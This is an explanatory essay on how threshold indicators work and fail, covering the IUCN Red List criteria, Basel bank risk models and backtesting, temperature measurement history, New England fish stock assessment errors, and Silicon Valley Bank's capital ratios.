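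Next, they must convert a 14-year decline to the ten-year period that IUCN used for this species. If the population shrank by the same percentage each year, it lost 68% in ten years. If it lost the same number of birds each year, the decline was 57% over the first ten years and 74% over the last ten. All three figures are between 50% and 80%, so the bush-crow is Endangered.

The encounter rates may also be wrong. Suppose the true 14-year decline could plausibly be between 60% and 90%. At a constant yearly percentage, the ten-year decline would be 48% to 81%, and the plausible categories would range from Vulnerable to Critically Endangered. The best estimate would still be Endangered, but a risk-averse assessor could choose Critically Endangered.

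IUCN moved the species from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2005. It judged that the decline had first passed 50% between 1994 and 2000, which fits both patterns of decline, since they pass 50% in about 1995 and 1997. The bird had therefore qualified as Endangered for at least five years before IUCN reclassified it.

### False alarms, misses and commercial fish

Listing a species may prompt people to save it, so its later fate is a poor test of the criteria. Researchers have instead applied the criteria to past cases and simulated species. A review by Akçakaya and colleagues describes a study of pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving. Using only data from before the extinction, assessors put the extinct species in high-risk categories and the survivors in low-risk ones, though assessors often read the same evidence differently. In simulations, the criteria identified species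 as threatened long before they died out. Most of the review's authors belong to the IUCN commission responsible for the List, and not everyone shares their confidence. A 2025 paper by G. J. Edgar is titled *IUCN Red List criteria fail to recognise most threatened and extinct species*.

Criterion A has caused the most trouble with commercial fish. In Schaefer's model, managers who fish an untouched stock down to the MSY level deliberately halve it. If this took less than three generations, the 1994 criteria would have classed the stock as Endangered. The 1996 Red List listed Atlantic cod as Vulnerable, and members raised concerns about commercial marine species at IUCN's congress that year. The review that followed led to the 2001 criteria, which raised the lowest decline threshold from 20% to 30% and added the more lenient A1 thresholds for declines whose causes have stopped.

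IUCN set the threshold at 30% to distinguish real declines from ordinary fluctuations. Suppose scientists estimate a population twice, ten years apart, with an error of about 20% each time. If the population has not changed, they will wrongly find a decline of at least 20% about 22% of the time, and one of at least 30% about 10% of the time. But if the population has halved, the chance of missing the decline rises from 5% with a 20% threshold to 12% with a 30% threshold.

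Tests on real fish suggest that the criteria do not exaggerate the danger much. *Extinction Risk and Overfishing* (Davies and Baum, 2012) compared Red List classifications with fishery assessments for 166 populations. The two agreed for 71% to 81% of the populations, depending on the fishery threshold used, and rarely put a population at opposite extremes. Some disagreement is to be expected, because a stock can be overfished without being close to extinction. Agreement does not prove a classification right, however, because stock assessments can also be wrong, as northern cod's was.

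*Reliability of indicators of decline in abundance* (Porszt and colleagues, 2012) tested how well 20 measures of decline predicted later declines in 18 populations of sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River, using records from 1938 to 2007. Every measure produced some errors. Comparing current numbers with a historical baseline generally predicted later declines better than criterion A's measure, the change over the last three generations. A three-generation window can miss a population that collapsed long ago and then stabilized at a low level. IUCN has since added a separate "Green Status" that compares species with an older baseline.

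### Classification without a fixed response

The Red List lacks one of the four parts of a trigger rule, a required response. IUCN states that the categories measure extinction risk and should not be used on their own to set priorities, which also depend on costs and the chance of success. By 2025 its assessors had classified 172,620 species, 48,646 of them as threatened, without having to decide who should act or how.

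Other institutions decide how to respond to the Red List's assessments. Governments use its data when proposing trade restrictions under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, and when deciding which species to protect by law. More than 100 countries have published national lists, often using IUCN's criteria. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, sets stricter conditions for projects in habitat important to Endangered or Critically Endangered species. Each institution can decide how much evidence it needs before it acts, so a listing can justify more surveys without being enough to stop a dam.

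The classifications still come under pressure despite this separation. Companies and governments may dispute a listing, and *2023 Report of the Standards and Petitions Committee* (Akçakaya, 2024) describes the seven-member IUCN committee that rules on petitions. Conservationists have also objected when a species moved to a safer category, because they feared that its protection would end. A species that recovers because of a conservation programme can lose its threatened status while still depending on that programme.

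## Banks measuring their own risk, 1996 to the present

A bank that reports more risk has to hold more capital, whereas IUCN's assessors lose nothing by moving a species into a higher-risk category. Yet from the 1990s regulators let large banks calculate the risk figures that set their own capital requirements. Basel I had given all company loans the same risk weight, which encouraged banks to choose riskier ones. The banks' own models distinguished between strong and weak borrowers and used information that supervisors did not have, so a rule based on them seemed likely to track risk more closely. But it also let a bank reduce its capital requirement by lowering its risk estimate.

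### Value at risk and the backtest

When the Basel Committee extended capital requirements to trading losses in 1996, it allowed a bank to use an internal model if its supervisor approved. These models estimate value at risk, the loss that a set of trading positions should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as one day in a hundred for a 99% daily value at risk. Banks typically estimate value at risk from one to three years of past price movements.

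Suppose a bank's daily trading results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 million. The worst 1% of days lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the daily value at risk is $23.3 million. The capital rule uses a ten-day period, so banks usually multiply the daily figure by the square root of ten, which gives $73.7 million. The rule then multiplies by at least three, so the bank needs at least $221 million of capital. If the bank had estimated the standard deviation at $8 million, the minimum would be $177 million.

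The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes the check on this temptation. Every quarter, the bank counts the days in the past year, about 250 trading days, when its loss was larger than the value at risk it had calculated. The Committee calls these days exceptions. A correct 99% model should have 2.5 a year on average, but luck plays a large part. If exceptions are independent of one another, the chance of exactly *k* is

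P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. A correct model will have no exceptions in 8.1% of years and exactly five in 6.7%. The table gives the capital multiplier for each count, along with the two kinds of error that supervisors would make if they rejected every model with at least that many exceptions.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Correct model rejected | Model that covers only 98% of days accepted | Model that covers only 97% of days accepted |
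|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | | | |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

A model that covers 97% of days instead of the required 99% understates value at risk by about a fifth, because its cut-off is at 1.88 standard deviations instead of 2.33. Rejecting models at five exceptions would miss one in eight such models and wrongly reject one correct model in nine. Rejecting at seven would clear nearly all the correct models but miss more than a third of the 97% models. The Committee decided that no single threshold was good enough and used the zones instead. In the yellow zone the multiplier normally rises, but the bank can try to show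 that its model is sound and that it was unlucky. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic, with an exception only for extraordinary market upheavals.

The Committee chose the increases in the multiplier to bring the capital requirement back to roughly what a correct model would have produced. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a model that covers 98% of days instead of the intended 99%. For a normal distribution, the 99% cut-off is 1.14 times the 98% cut-off, so the multiplier rises from three to about 3.4.

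This makes the penalty mild for a bank that deliberately understates its risk. On the probabilities in the table, a bank with 97% coverage would face an average multiplier of about 3.64. Since its reported value at risk is a fifth too low, it would hold capital of about 2.94 times its true value at risk. An honest bank would hold about 3.05 times, because bad luck sometimes puts it in the yellow zone. The understating bank still holds slightly less capital after the penalty, and much less while the exceptions are accumulating. The stronger deterrent is supervisors' power to investigate the model and forbid the bank to use it.

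The Committee acknowledged that the method was immature. Banks had not settled on a single way to backtest. The test covers one-day losses, although the capital rule uses ten-day losses, because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison. The Committee adopted the framework, "though limited and imperfect", because it thought the alternatives were pure judgement or a rule that gave banks no reason to improve their models.

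Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the exceptions of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from a correct model. But that average combined 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, about 1.5 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that, so it hid that the models overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. UBS had 25 exceptions in one quarter, when a correct model would produce about 2.5 in a whole year.

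### Probability of default

Basel II, which replaced Basel I, extended internal models to lending, and German banks began using it in 2007. A bank could keep fixed risk weights, which were still 100% for most loans to companies without a credit rating, or apply to use its own ratings. Under the internal ratings approach, the bank estimates the chance that each borrower will default within the next year, called the probability of default. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default, what share of that the bank would lose, and the loan's remaining life.

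A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. For a borrower with a default probability of 0.38%, the median among German loans in one large study, the standard settings give a capital requirement of 5.19 for every 100 of unsecured lending, compared with 8 under Basel I. The requirement rises steeply with default probability among the safest borrowers and then flattens, so slightly lowering a very low estimate reduces the required capital a lot.

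Those low probabilities are also the hardest to check. A bank can test value at risk 250 times a year, but it can test a default probability only once per borrower. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 companies and puts each one's chance of default at 0.1%, when the true figure is 0.2%. It expects one default a year and should expect two. Even if defaults are independent, it will see one or none in about 41% of years. In practice companies tend to fail together in recessions, so a bank can go years without any sign that its estimate is wrong.

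Supervisors therefore relied on approving the models in advance. In Germany a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined the models portfolio by portfolio. Some banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and each needed regular revalidation.

### When banks rated the same risks

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports an exercise in which 32 major banks used their own models to rate the same governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For some outliers, the difference could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction. Under the US rules, a drop of two points can take a bank from well capitalized to the edge of being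 undercapitalized.

The banks' estimates differed least for companies and most for governments. Governments rarely default, so the banks had little data to estimate from, and the Committee thought this might explain part of the spread.

Trading models varied too. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 17 banks ran their models on the same hypothetical portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the average. When the Committee recalculated value at risk using the same length of price history, scaling and percentile method for each bank, the spread fell by about a third. Complex products tended to produce more variation. But between two exercises a year apart, the spread narrowed for a relatively new type of model, which covers the risk that traded bonds default or are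 downgraded. The Committee suggested that industry practice had matured, and by then supervisors had approved all the models in the sample.

These exercises are good evidence that the banks' models disagreed, but they reveal little about the banks' motives. Banks did not have to hold capital against a hypothetical portfolio, so a bank gained nothing directly by reporting a low risk estimate, although it may have built the model with its real portfolio in mind. The Committee did not try to judge which models were right.

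Banks also disagree about the risk of real loans. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared the default probabilities that nine large US banks gave to loans they shared. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently high or low, so the differences look mostly like noise. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace such differences to the banks' models, incentives and private information about a borrower. They also find that borrowers pay more when lenders disagree for these reasons.

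If banks' risk estimates differ only through honest disagreement, the errors should fall in both directions and have little to do with how short of capital a bank is. If banks are deliberately underestimating risk, the errors should be mostly on the low side, and largest where a low estimate saves the most. Three groups of researchers looked for this second pattern.

### Evidence that banks shaded their estimates

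Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, took advantage of the slow approval of German banks' risk models. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted internal ratings, and each moved its loan portfolios to the new approach in stages. During the transition, a bank estimated default probabilities for all its loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the portfolios that had moved. Two banks lending to the same company might therefore both estimate its default probability, with only one bank's estimate affecting its capital requirement.

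For the same company in the same year, the estimates that counted toward capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Correcting the median loan for that gap would raise its capital requirement from 5.19 to between 5.85 and 6.09 per 100 lent. Losses on the loans with lower estimates were at least as high, and their interest rates were higher. The banks would be unlikely to charge more if they believed those borrowers were safer. Behn and colleagues could infer interest rates, from repayments and company accounts, for only a small part of the sample, so the interest-rate evidence is weaker than the default figures.

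The gap between estimated and actual defaults was widest for the borrowers with the lowest estimates, for whom a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. The table divides the loans under internal ratings into four groups with the same number of loans in each.

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital per 100, from reported figures | Capital per 100, from actual defaults |
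|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as high | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Across the whole sample, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The data run to 2012 and include a recession, so some of the defaults may have been bad luck. But the banks underestimated defaults every year, including during the recovery, and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on loans where their estimates had no effect on capital. Banks with thin capital also gave lower estimates than well-capitalized banks for the same company.

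The worst estimates were for loans that banks made after the reform. In 2009 and 2010, these estimates understated defaults by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before the reform. The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when a loan moved to the new approach. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not alleging fraud. Models depend partly on judgements about things like the quality of a company's management, and a loan officer who leaves out a bad impression has not broken any rule. A model that worked well when supervisors approved it can become biased in this way without anybody changing the model.

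Large American loans often have several lenders, and banks using or preparing to use internal ratings report their risk estimates for these loans to the authorities. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013 to measure how far each of 15 banks was from the median estimate for the same loan. One bank was on average 25% below the median and another was 69% above it. The second bank's high estimates raised its own capital requirement, or would have once its ratings counted, so not all of the differences can come from banks trying to lower their requirements.

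But the differences also depended on capital. A bank whose ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower gave estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. The pattern held when Plosser and Santos compared the same bank at different times, so it is hard to explain by some banks being more optimistic than others. It was stronger for large loans and for private companies, where outsiders have less information with which to challenge a rating. Weaker banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they had left out of the ratings. Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with later defaults, so their results show that weakly capitalized banks tended to give lower estimates than other lenders, but not which lenders were right.

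For trading risk, Begley and colleagues compared each bank's exceptions with its equity. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. That increase alone is about twice the total number a correct model would produce in a quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger value at risk, so risk-taking alone should not increase the number of exceptions. The study compares banks within the same quarter, which accounts for general market turmoil, but a bank that lost equity in the crisis might also have had a worse model.

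To separate the two, they compared banks on either side of the border between the green and yellow zones. A fifth exception puts a bank in the yellow zone and raises its multiplier by 0.40, but a sixth adds only 0.10, so a bank just over the line has less to lose from another. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Model quality could explain part of this gap, since a model with five exceptions is more likely to be bad than a model with four, but the gap is so large that quality probably doesn't explain all of it. In 2008 the trading charge averaged only 4.1% of the banks' core capital, so understated loan risk was the larger problem.

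### The case for keeping models

The Basel Committee found that most of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in their assets, which is what a risk-based rule should produce. Banks also ranked borrowers' riskiness consistently, so the models contained useful information even when their absolute risk estimates were wrong.

The German figures show the drawback of returning to fixed weights. For the three safer groups of loans, Basel I's 8 per 100 is closer than the models' figures to the requirement based on actual defaults. For the riskiest group, which cherry-picking favours, actual defaults imply 14.3. The models gave 13.5, while the fixed weight would give a little over half of what was needed. The models ranked the four groups correctly, but their errors were largest where the capital saved was greatest.

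The Basel Committee also defends some variation in how banks measure risk, because if they all used the same method, they might all make the same mistake. That is a reason to tolerate noise, but not estimates that tend to be too low when a bank is short of capital. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, but they do not weigh the harm from understated risk against the possible benefits of the extra lending that the models encouraged.

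### Limits on models and the output floor

The Committee kept internal models but restricted their use. In 2013 it proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which reflects the size of extreme losses as well as their frequency. It also proposed prescribing more of the modelling choices and having supervisors approve models separately for each trading desk, so that they could reject one without rejecting them all. In 2016 its governing body agreed on a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, and planned to limit credit models, partly through floors.

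The final package, from December 2017, stops banks from using the advanced version of internal ratings for loans to other banks and large companies. They can still estimate the probability of default for these borrowers, but supervisors set the other figures. The package also includes an output floor, which applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the models' total) and (0.725 × the standardized total)

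Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 under the standardized weights and 600 under its models. The floor raises the 600 to 725, which raises the capital requirement, at 8%, from 48 to 58. In the German data, a bank with only the safest group of loans would have needed 1.9 of capital per 100 of loans under its models. With a standard weight of 100%, the floor would raise that to 5.8, close to the 6.1 that actual defaults imply.

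Because the floor applies to the bank as a whole, a bank can still understate the risk of some loans if its models give high enough figures for others. The floor also brings back some of the cherry-picking problem, because once a bank is at the floor, only the standardized weights matter. But it does limit the total gain from optimistic modelling, without requiring supervisors to prove that any particular estimate is dishonest. To work, the floor has to be independent of the models. In the trading exercise, one floor relied on banks' own ratings and varied between banks more than any of the models it was supposed to restrain.

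Adoption has been slow and uneven. In the EU, the new rules have applied to lending since January 2025. The floor started at 50%, is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some mortgages and loans to unrated companies. The EU has postponed the trading rules twice, to January 2027. The UK's version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and its floor also reaches 72.5% in 2030. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* warns that national changes have left international banks with several versions of the standard to follow.

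The United States has not adopted the package. In 2023 its regulators proposed to bar large banks from using internal models for credit risk, and banks opposed the plan. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew it in March 2026 and issued three new proposals. These set no date for banks to comply, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. At the start of December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing the final rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The largest American banks now calculate their capital ratios with both their own credit models and the standardized weights, and the lower ratio counts, which for lending has much the same effect as a floor of 100%.

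## How capital ratios and stock estimates became accepted, and how accurate they are now

The standardized weights that limit banks' models are themselves rough, and supervisors have no true measure of risk to check the weights or the models against. Fisheries scientists can't count every fish to check an assessment. Both groups have still improved their measurements. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, and their solution helps explain how people can refine an indicator without a better one to check it against.

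### Thermometers without a true temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Eighteenth-century instrument makers marked a thermometer at the points where water freezes and boils, then divided the interval into equal degrees. The boiling point was hard to mark consistently because the reading varies with the air pressure and the vessel. The Royal Society set up a committee in 1776 to address the problem, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

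Even after the marks were settled, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed at every point between those marks. These readings come from *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equally spaced degree marks on a thermometer are correct only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Testing that requires knowing the true temperature, which is what the thermometer is meant to measure.

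In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Regnault got around the problem by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when the air inside them had different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air, although he had not proved that air expands evenly. Later physicists defined temperature through the theory of heat and used that definition to correct the air thermometer.

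Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarizes it, people start from an imperfect position and correct it using what they learn. Passing Regnault's test doesn't prove that an instrument is accurate. A workshop could make a hundred water thermometers that agreed perfectly with each other, and all of them would read 5 when a mercury thermometer read 25.

### A second ratio, a common definition and stress tests

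The risk weights in the denominator of Basel I's capital ratio were crude, and each country could decide for itself what to count as capital in the numerator.

The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without any weights, is a check on the denominator of the risk-weighted ratio. Take two banks with $1,000 million of assets each. One owns only government bonds, which had a weight of zero, and has $35 million of capital. It passes any risk-weighted test, but its leverage ratio of 3.5% is below the American minimum of 4%. The other has only company loans, which had a weight of 100%, and $60 million of capital. Its leverage ratio and risk-weighted ratio are both 6%, so it passes the leverage test but falls short of the risk-weighted minimum of 8%. American regulators used both ratios from the start of prompt corrective action.

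Work on the numerator took longer. Basel III, the agreement that followed the 2008 crisis, emphasized common equity, meaning shareholders' money and retained profits, and set out what banks had to deduct from it. One dispute was over bonds that had lost value but had not been sold. In 2012 American regulators proposed that banks count gains and losses on unsold bonds that they might sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 1*. Banks objected that their capital would swing too much. The final rule required this only of banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and let all others opt out permanently (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

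A capital ratio reflects losses only after the bank has recorded them, and a stress test addresses that delay. The bank or its supervisor assumes a severe recession, projects the bank's income and losses over the next nine quarters, and calculates how far the ratio would fall. In the United States, supervisors use the result to set the extra capital a large bank must hold above the minimum. The Federal Reserve first ran such a test on the largest banks in 2009 and published each bank's result.

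### Surveys, retrospective checks and review

Since 1978, Canadian scientists have run a yearly research survey of northern cod that does not depend on the fleet's catches. The survey's lower estimates proved closer to the truth than those based on the trawlers' catch rates.

Retrospective checks apply something like Regnault's test to a stock assessment. Scientists take the latest assessment, remove the final year of data, run the model again and compare the two estimates for the last year that remains. They repeat this, removing one more year each time. The average relative difference, usually over five to seven reruns, is a statistic called Mohn's rho:

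ρ = average of (estimate without the later data − estimate with it) ÷ estimate with it

If a rerun with data up to 2007 gives an estimate of 120,000 tons for that year's stock, and the full assessment gives 100,000, the relative difference is 0.2. A rho near zero means new data have not moved the estimates consistently in one direction. When rho is large, assessors sometimes divide the latest estimate by 1 + rho.

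Outside review was another addition. Reviewers can reject a New England stock assessment as too uncertain for setting quotas, as they have done for Georges Bank yellowtail flounder. Some fisheries bodies also test their quota rules by simulation before using them, as the whaling scientists did.

The table dates these steps from the first binding triggers. For banks that is the end of 1992, when the full 8% minimum and the American rules both applied, and for fish it is 1970, the year of ICNAF's first quotas.

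| Step | Year | Years after the first binding trigger |
|---|---|---|
| *Banks* | | |
| Leverage ratio in US rules | 1992 | 0 |
| Basel rules on publishing risk and capital data | 2004 | 12 |
| First US stress test of the largest banks | 2009 | 17 |
| Common definition of capital agreed | 2010 | 18 |
| International leverage minimum agreed | 2016 | 24 |
| *Fish* | | |
| Annual research survey of northern cod | 1978 | 8 |
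| Repeated overestimates documented in herring | 1985 | 15 |
| First outside review of northern cod | 1986 | 16 |
| Mohn's rho | 1999 | 29 |
| Simulation-tested quota rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna | 2022 | 52 |

The dates would differ somewhat for other fish stocks and countries. Surveys off New England, for example, began in the 1960s. But most features of what people now call a mature indicator arrived more than a decade after regulators began enforcing a number. Enforcement may not have caused these developments, since several followed a fish stock collapse or a banking crisis.

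### New England groundfish, 2004–2014

Groundfish are species that live near the seabed, such as cod, haddock and flounder. After a court found that New England's plan for them broke federal law, managers adopted stricter fishing targets and set quotas to match from 2004. Although they had research surveys, retrospective checks and outside review, nine of the 14 stocks they had been trying to rebuild were still not rebuilt a decade later.

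Wiedenmann and Jensen found in *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish* (2018) that fleets had caught 29% less than the target on average, so the overfishing was not mainly caused by fleets exceeding their quotas. Yet they removed fish from the stocks at a rate 151% above the target, about two and a half times what managers intended. The quotas were too high because scientists had overestimated the stocks.

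Wiedenmann and Jensen compared each assessment's estimate of stock size in its final year with the estimate for the same year in the most recent assessment. The original estimates were 64% too high on average. In the three assessments that managers used to set the quotas for 2004 to 2012, they were 82% too high on average, and 78% of the estimates were too high. With an error of 82%, a quota meant to take 20% of a stock takes 36%. The estimate of the stock's size at the start of the forecast was the largest source of error in 73% of the quota projections they reran. Weaker year classes and lighter fish than expected accounted for most of the rest.

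The 1987 assessment of northern cod had a similar error, about 67% by the scientists' own later figures. New England's assessors used methods that had improved for another 15 to 20 years, but their estimates were no more accurate on average.

The retrospective checks also gave little warning of large errors. Wiedenmann and Jensen found that rho explained about 3% of the variation in later error, and that the assessments' own stated uncertainty explained almost none. For Gulf of Maine cod in 2008, rho was only 0.2, but the estimate was 293% too high, or nearly four times the later figure. Dividing the estimate by 1 + rho, or 1.2, would still have left it at more than three times the later figure. For one yellowtail flounder stock, rho was above 1, but the error was only 22%.

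A retrospective check reruns the same assessment with different amounts of data, so it cannot reveal a mistake that every run shares. Between the 2008 and 2012 assessments of Gulf of Maine cod, scientists revised the landings, the discards, the relationship between length and weight, and the survey index. Those revisions lowered the stock estimates for 1993 to 2005 by 17% to 37%. The biggest change was to the estimated number of fish born in 2005, which fell from almost 24 million to 9 million.

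The size of the errors is uncertain because Wiedenmann and Jensen had to use later assessments in place of true values. Many of those assessments showed signs of overestimating too, which would make the real errors larger. The estimated errors also depend heavily on assumptions. For Gulf of Maine cod, the average error was 101% if natural mortality had stayed constant and 54% if it had doubled in recent years. Wiedenmann and Jensen could not establish a cause for the pattern. Possible causes were unreported catches, rising natural deaths and a shift of fish into the surveyed areas.

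The bias is not universal, however. Ralston and colleagues found no consistent bias in the Pacific coast assessments they compared, so managers there can reasonably handle the error with a buffer. In New England, a buffer sized for random error would have been far too small, and the error hurt the fleets as well as the fish. Wiedenmann and Jensen estimate that if managers had hit their targets, catches of the nine stocks they modelled would have been 45% lower in 2004 but 120% higher by 2014. The catches over the whole period would have been worth $126 million more, though haddock on Georges Bank accounts for most of that.

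### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, was about the sixteenth largest bank in the United States when it failed on 10 March 2023. At the end of 2022 its common equity was 12% of its risk-weighted assets, compared with an average of 10% at other large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. It also exceeded the leverage minimum. Supervisors had given its capital their highest rating in August 2022, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review.

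SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds at very low interest rates. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond paying 1.64% a year, the yield on most of SVB's bonds, is worth about 81 cents on the dollar once investors can get 4% elsewhere. But a bank that intends to keep a bond until repayment can classify it as "held to maturity" and record it at cost. Banks do not have to count changes in these bonds' market value in their capital, as the Boston Fed's *Signs of SVB's failure likely hidden by obscure 'HTM' accounting designation* (2023) explains. SVB's accounts listed its held-to-maturity bonds at $91 billion, but their market value was $76 billion, according to the Financial Times' *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers* (2023).

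SVB had also opted out of counting losses on its other bonds, classified as "available for sale". The Federal Reserve calculated what SVB's ratio would have been with those losses included. The last row below extends the calculation to the held-to-maturity bonds, using the same allowance for tax.

| Losses counted | Common equity, $ billion | Ratio to risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| None of the unrealized losses (the official figure) | 13.7 | 12.1% |
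| Losses on available-for-sale bonds | 11.8 | 10.4% |
| Losses on all bonds | About 0.7 | Under 1% |

A second measure helps only with errors it does not share with the first. The leverage ratio did not help here because it uses the same numerator, so it left out the same $15 billion.

There is a case for the official treatment, because if a bank keeps a bond until it matures, the government or agency that issued it pays in full and the loss never happens. But the bank may have to sell early if its depositors leave, and 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning. SVB had been well capitalized two days earlier.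 The FDIC estimated in May 2023 that its insurance fund would lose about $16 billion, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

Correcting the numerator would not have been enough to identify SVB. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) estimated that after interest rates rose, American banks' assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than their accounts showed. About 500 banks, a tenth of the total, had larger unrecognized losses than SVB, and a tenth had less capital even after counting the losses. SVB stood out for its funding, since only 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. A ratio that marked down bonds but left out deposits could also make a stable bank look insolvent, because banks often pay depositors less than the market rate, and this advantage is worth more when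 rates are high. Only a few of the banks that Jiang and colleagues thought at risk had failed by early 2024, although their calculations leave out the government's intervention.

Supervisors had figures pointing to the problem by June 2022, when a Federal Reserve staff report listed SVB among the banks with the highest unrealized losses relative to capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The losses were also in SVB's public filings, but few people acted on them. On 1 March 2023, only one of the 24 analysts covering SVB's shares recommended selling.

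SVB's own models made matters worse. In April 2022 the bank responded to a breach of its interest-rate risk limit by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay. That November, examiners wrote to SVB that its simulations were unreliable and had given a false sense of safety. A supervisory stress test might have done better, but only if its scenario had included rising rates.

In 2023 regulators proposed that all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital. The proposal, since replaced, still left out held-to-maturity bonds, which accounted for 85% of SVB's losses on securities. It would also have given banks a reason to reclassify bonds as held-to-maturity. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) cites a study that found banks moved $900 billion of securities into that category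 during 2022, avoiding showing $175 billion in losses. Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to do this.

### Agreement and accuracy

Anyone with SVB's accounts and the rulebook would have calculated a capital ratio of 12.1%. Bankers, supervisors and investors agreed on how to compute the ratio after decades of negotiation. This agreement lets people compare banks and makes it hard for a bank to dispute that it has crossed a threshold. But it is no evidence that a bank with a ratio of 12.1% can absorb its losses without help from the insurance fund.

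Experts disagree more about stock estimates than about capital ratios. Assessors still argue about natural mortality and which index to trust, and two competent teams can produce different figures from the same data. Yet Pacific coast estimates seem to be right on average. An outsider who judged maturity by how little the experts disagreed would have wrongly trusted SVB's ratio over a Pacific stock estimate.

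So these indicators can fairly be called mature in the sense that their procedures are settled, documented and open to challenge. Their accuracy varies from place to place, and an accurate indicator can become inaccurate, as capital ratios did for many American banks when interest rates rose in 2022.

### What made improvement possible

Indicators improve fastest when outcomes are frequent. Regnault could test a thermometer as often as he liked, and regulators come closest to that with trading-risk models, which produce 250 results a year. Fish assessments get new survey and catch data every year, though it took four years to discover the large error in the 2008 estimate for Gulf of Maine cod. Bank failures come in clusters, and in the long gaps between them, a capital ratio that predicts failure poorly looks as reliable as one that predicts it well.

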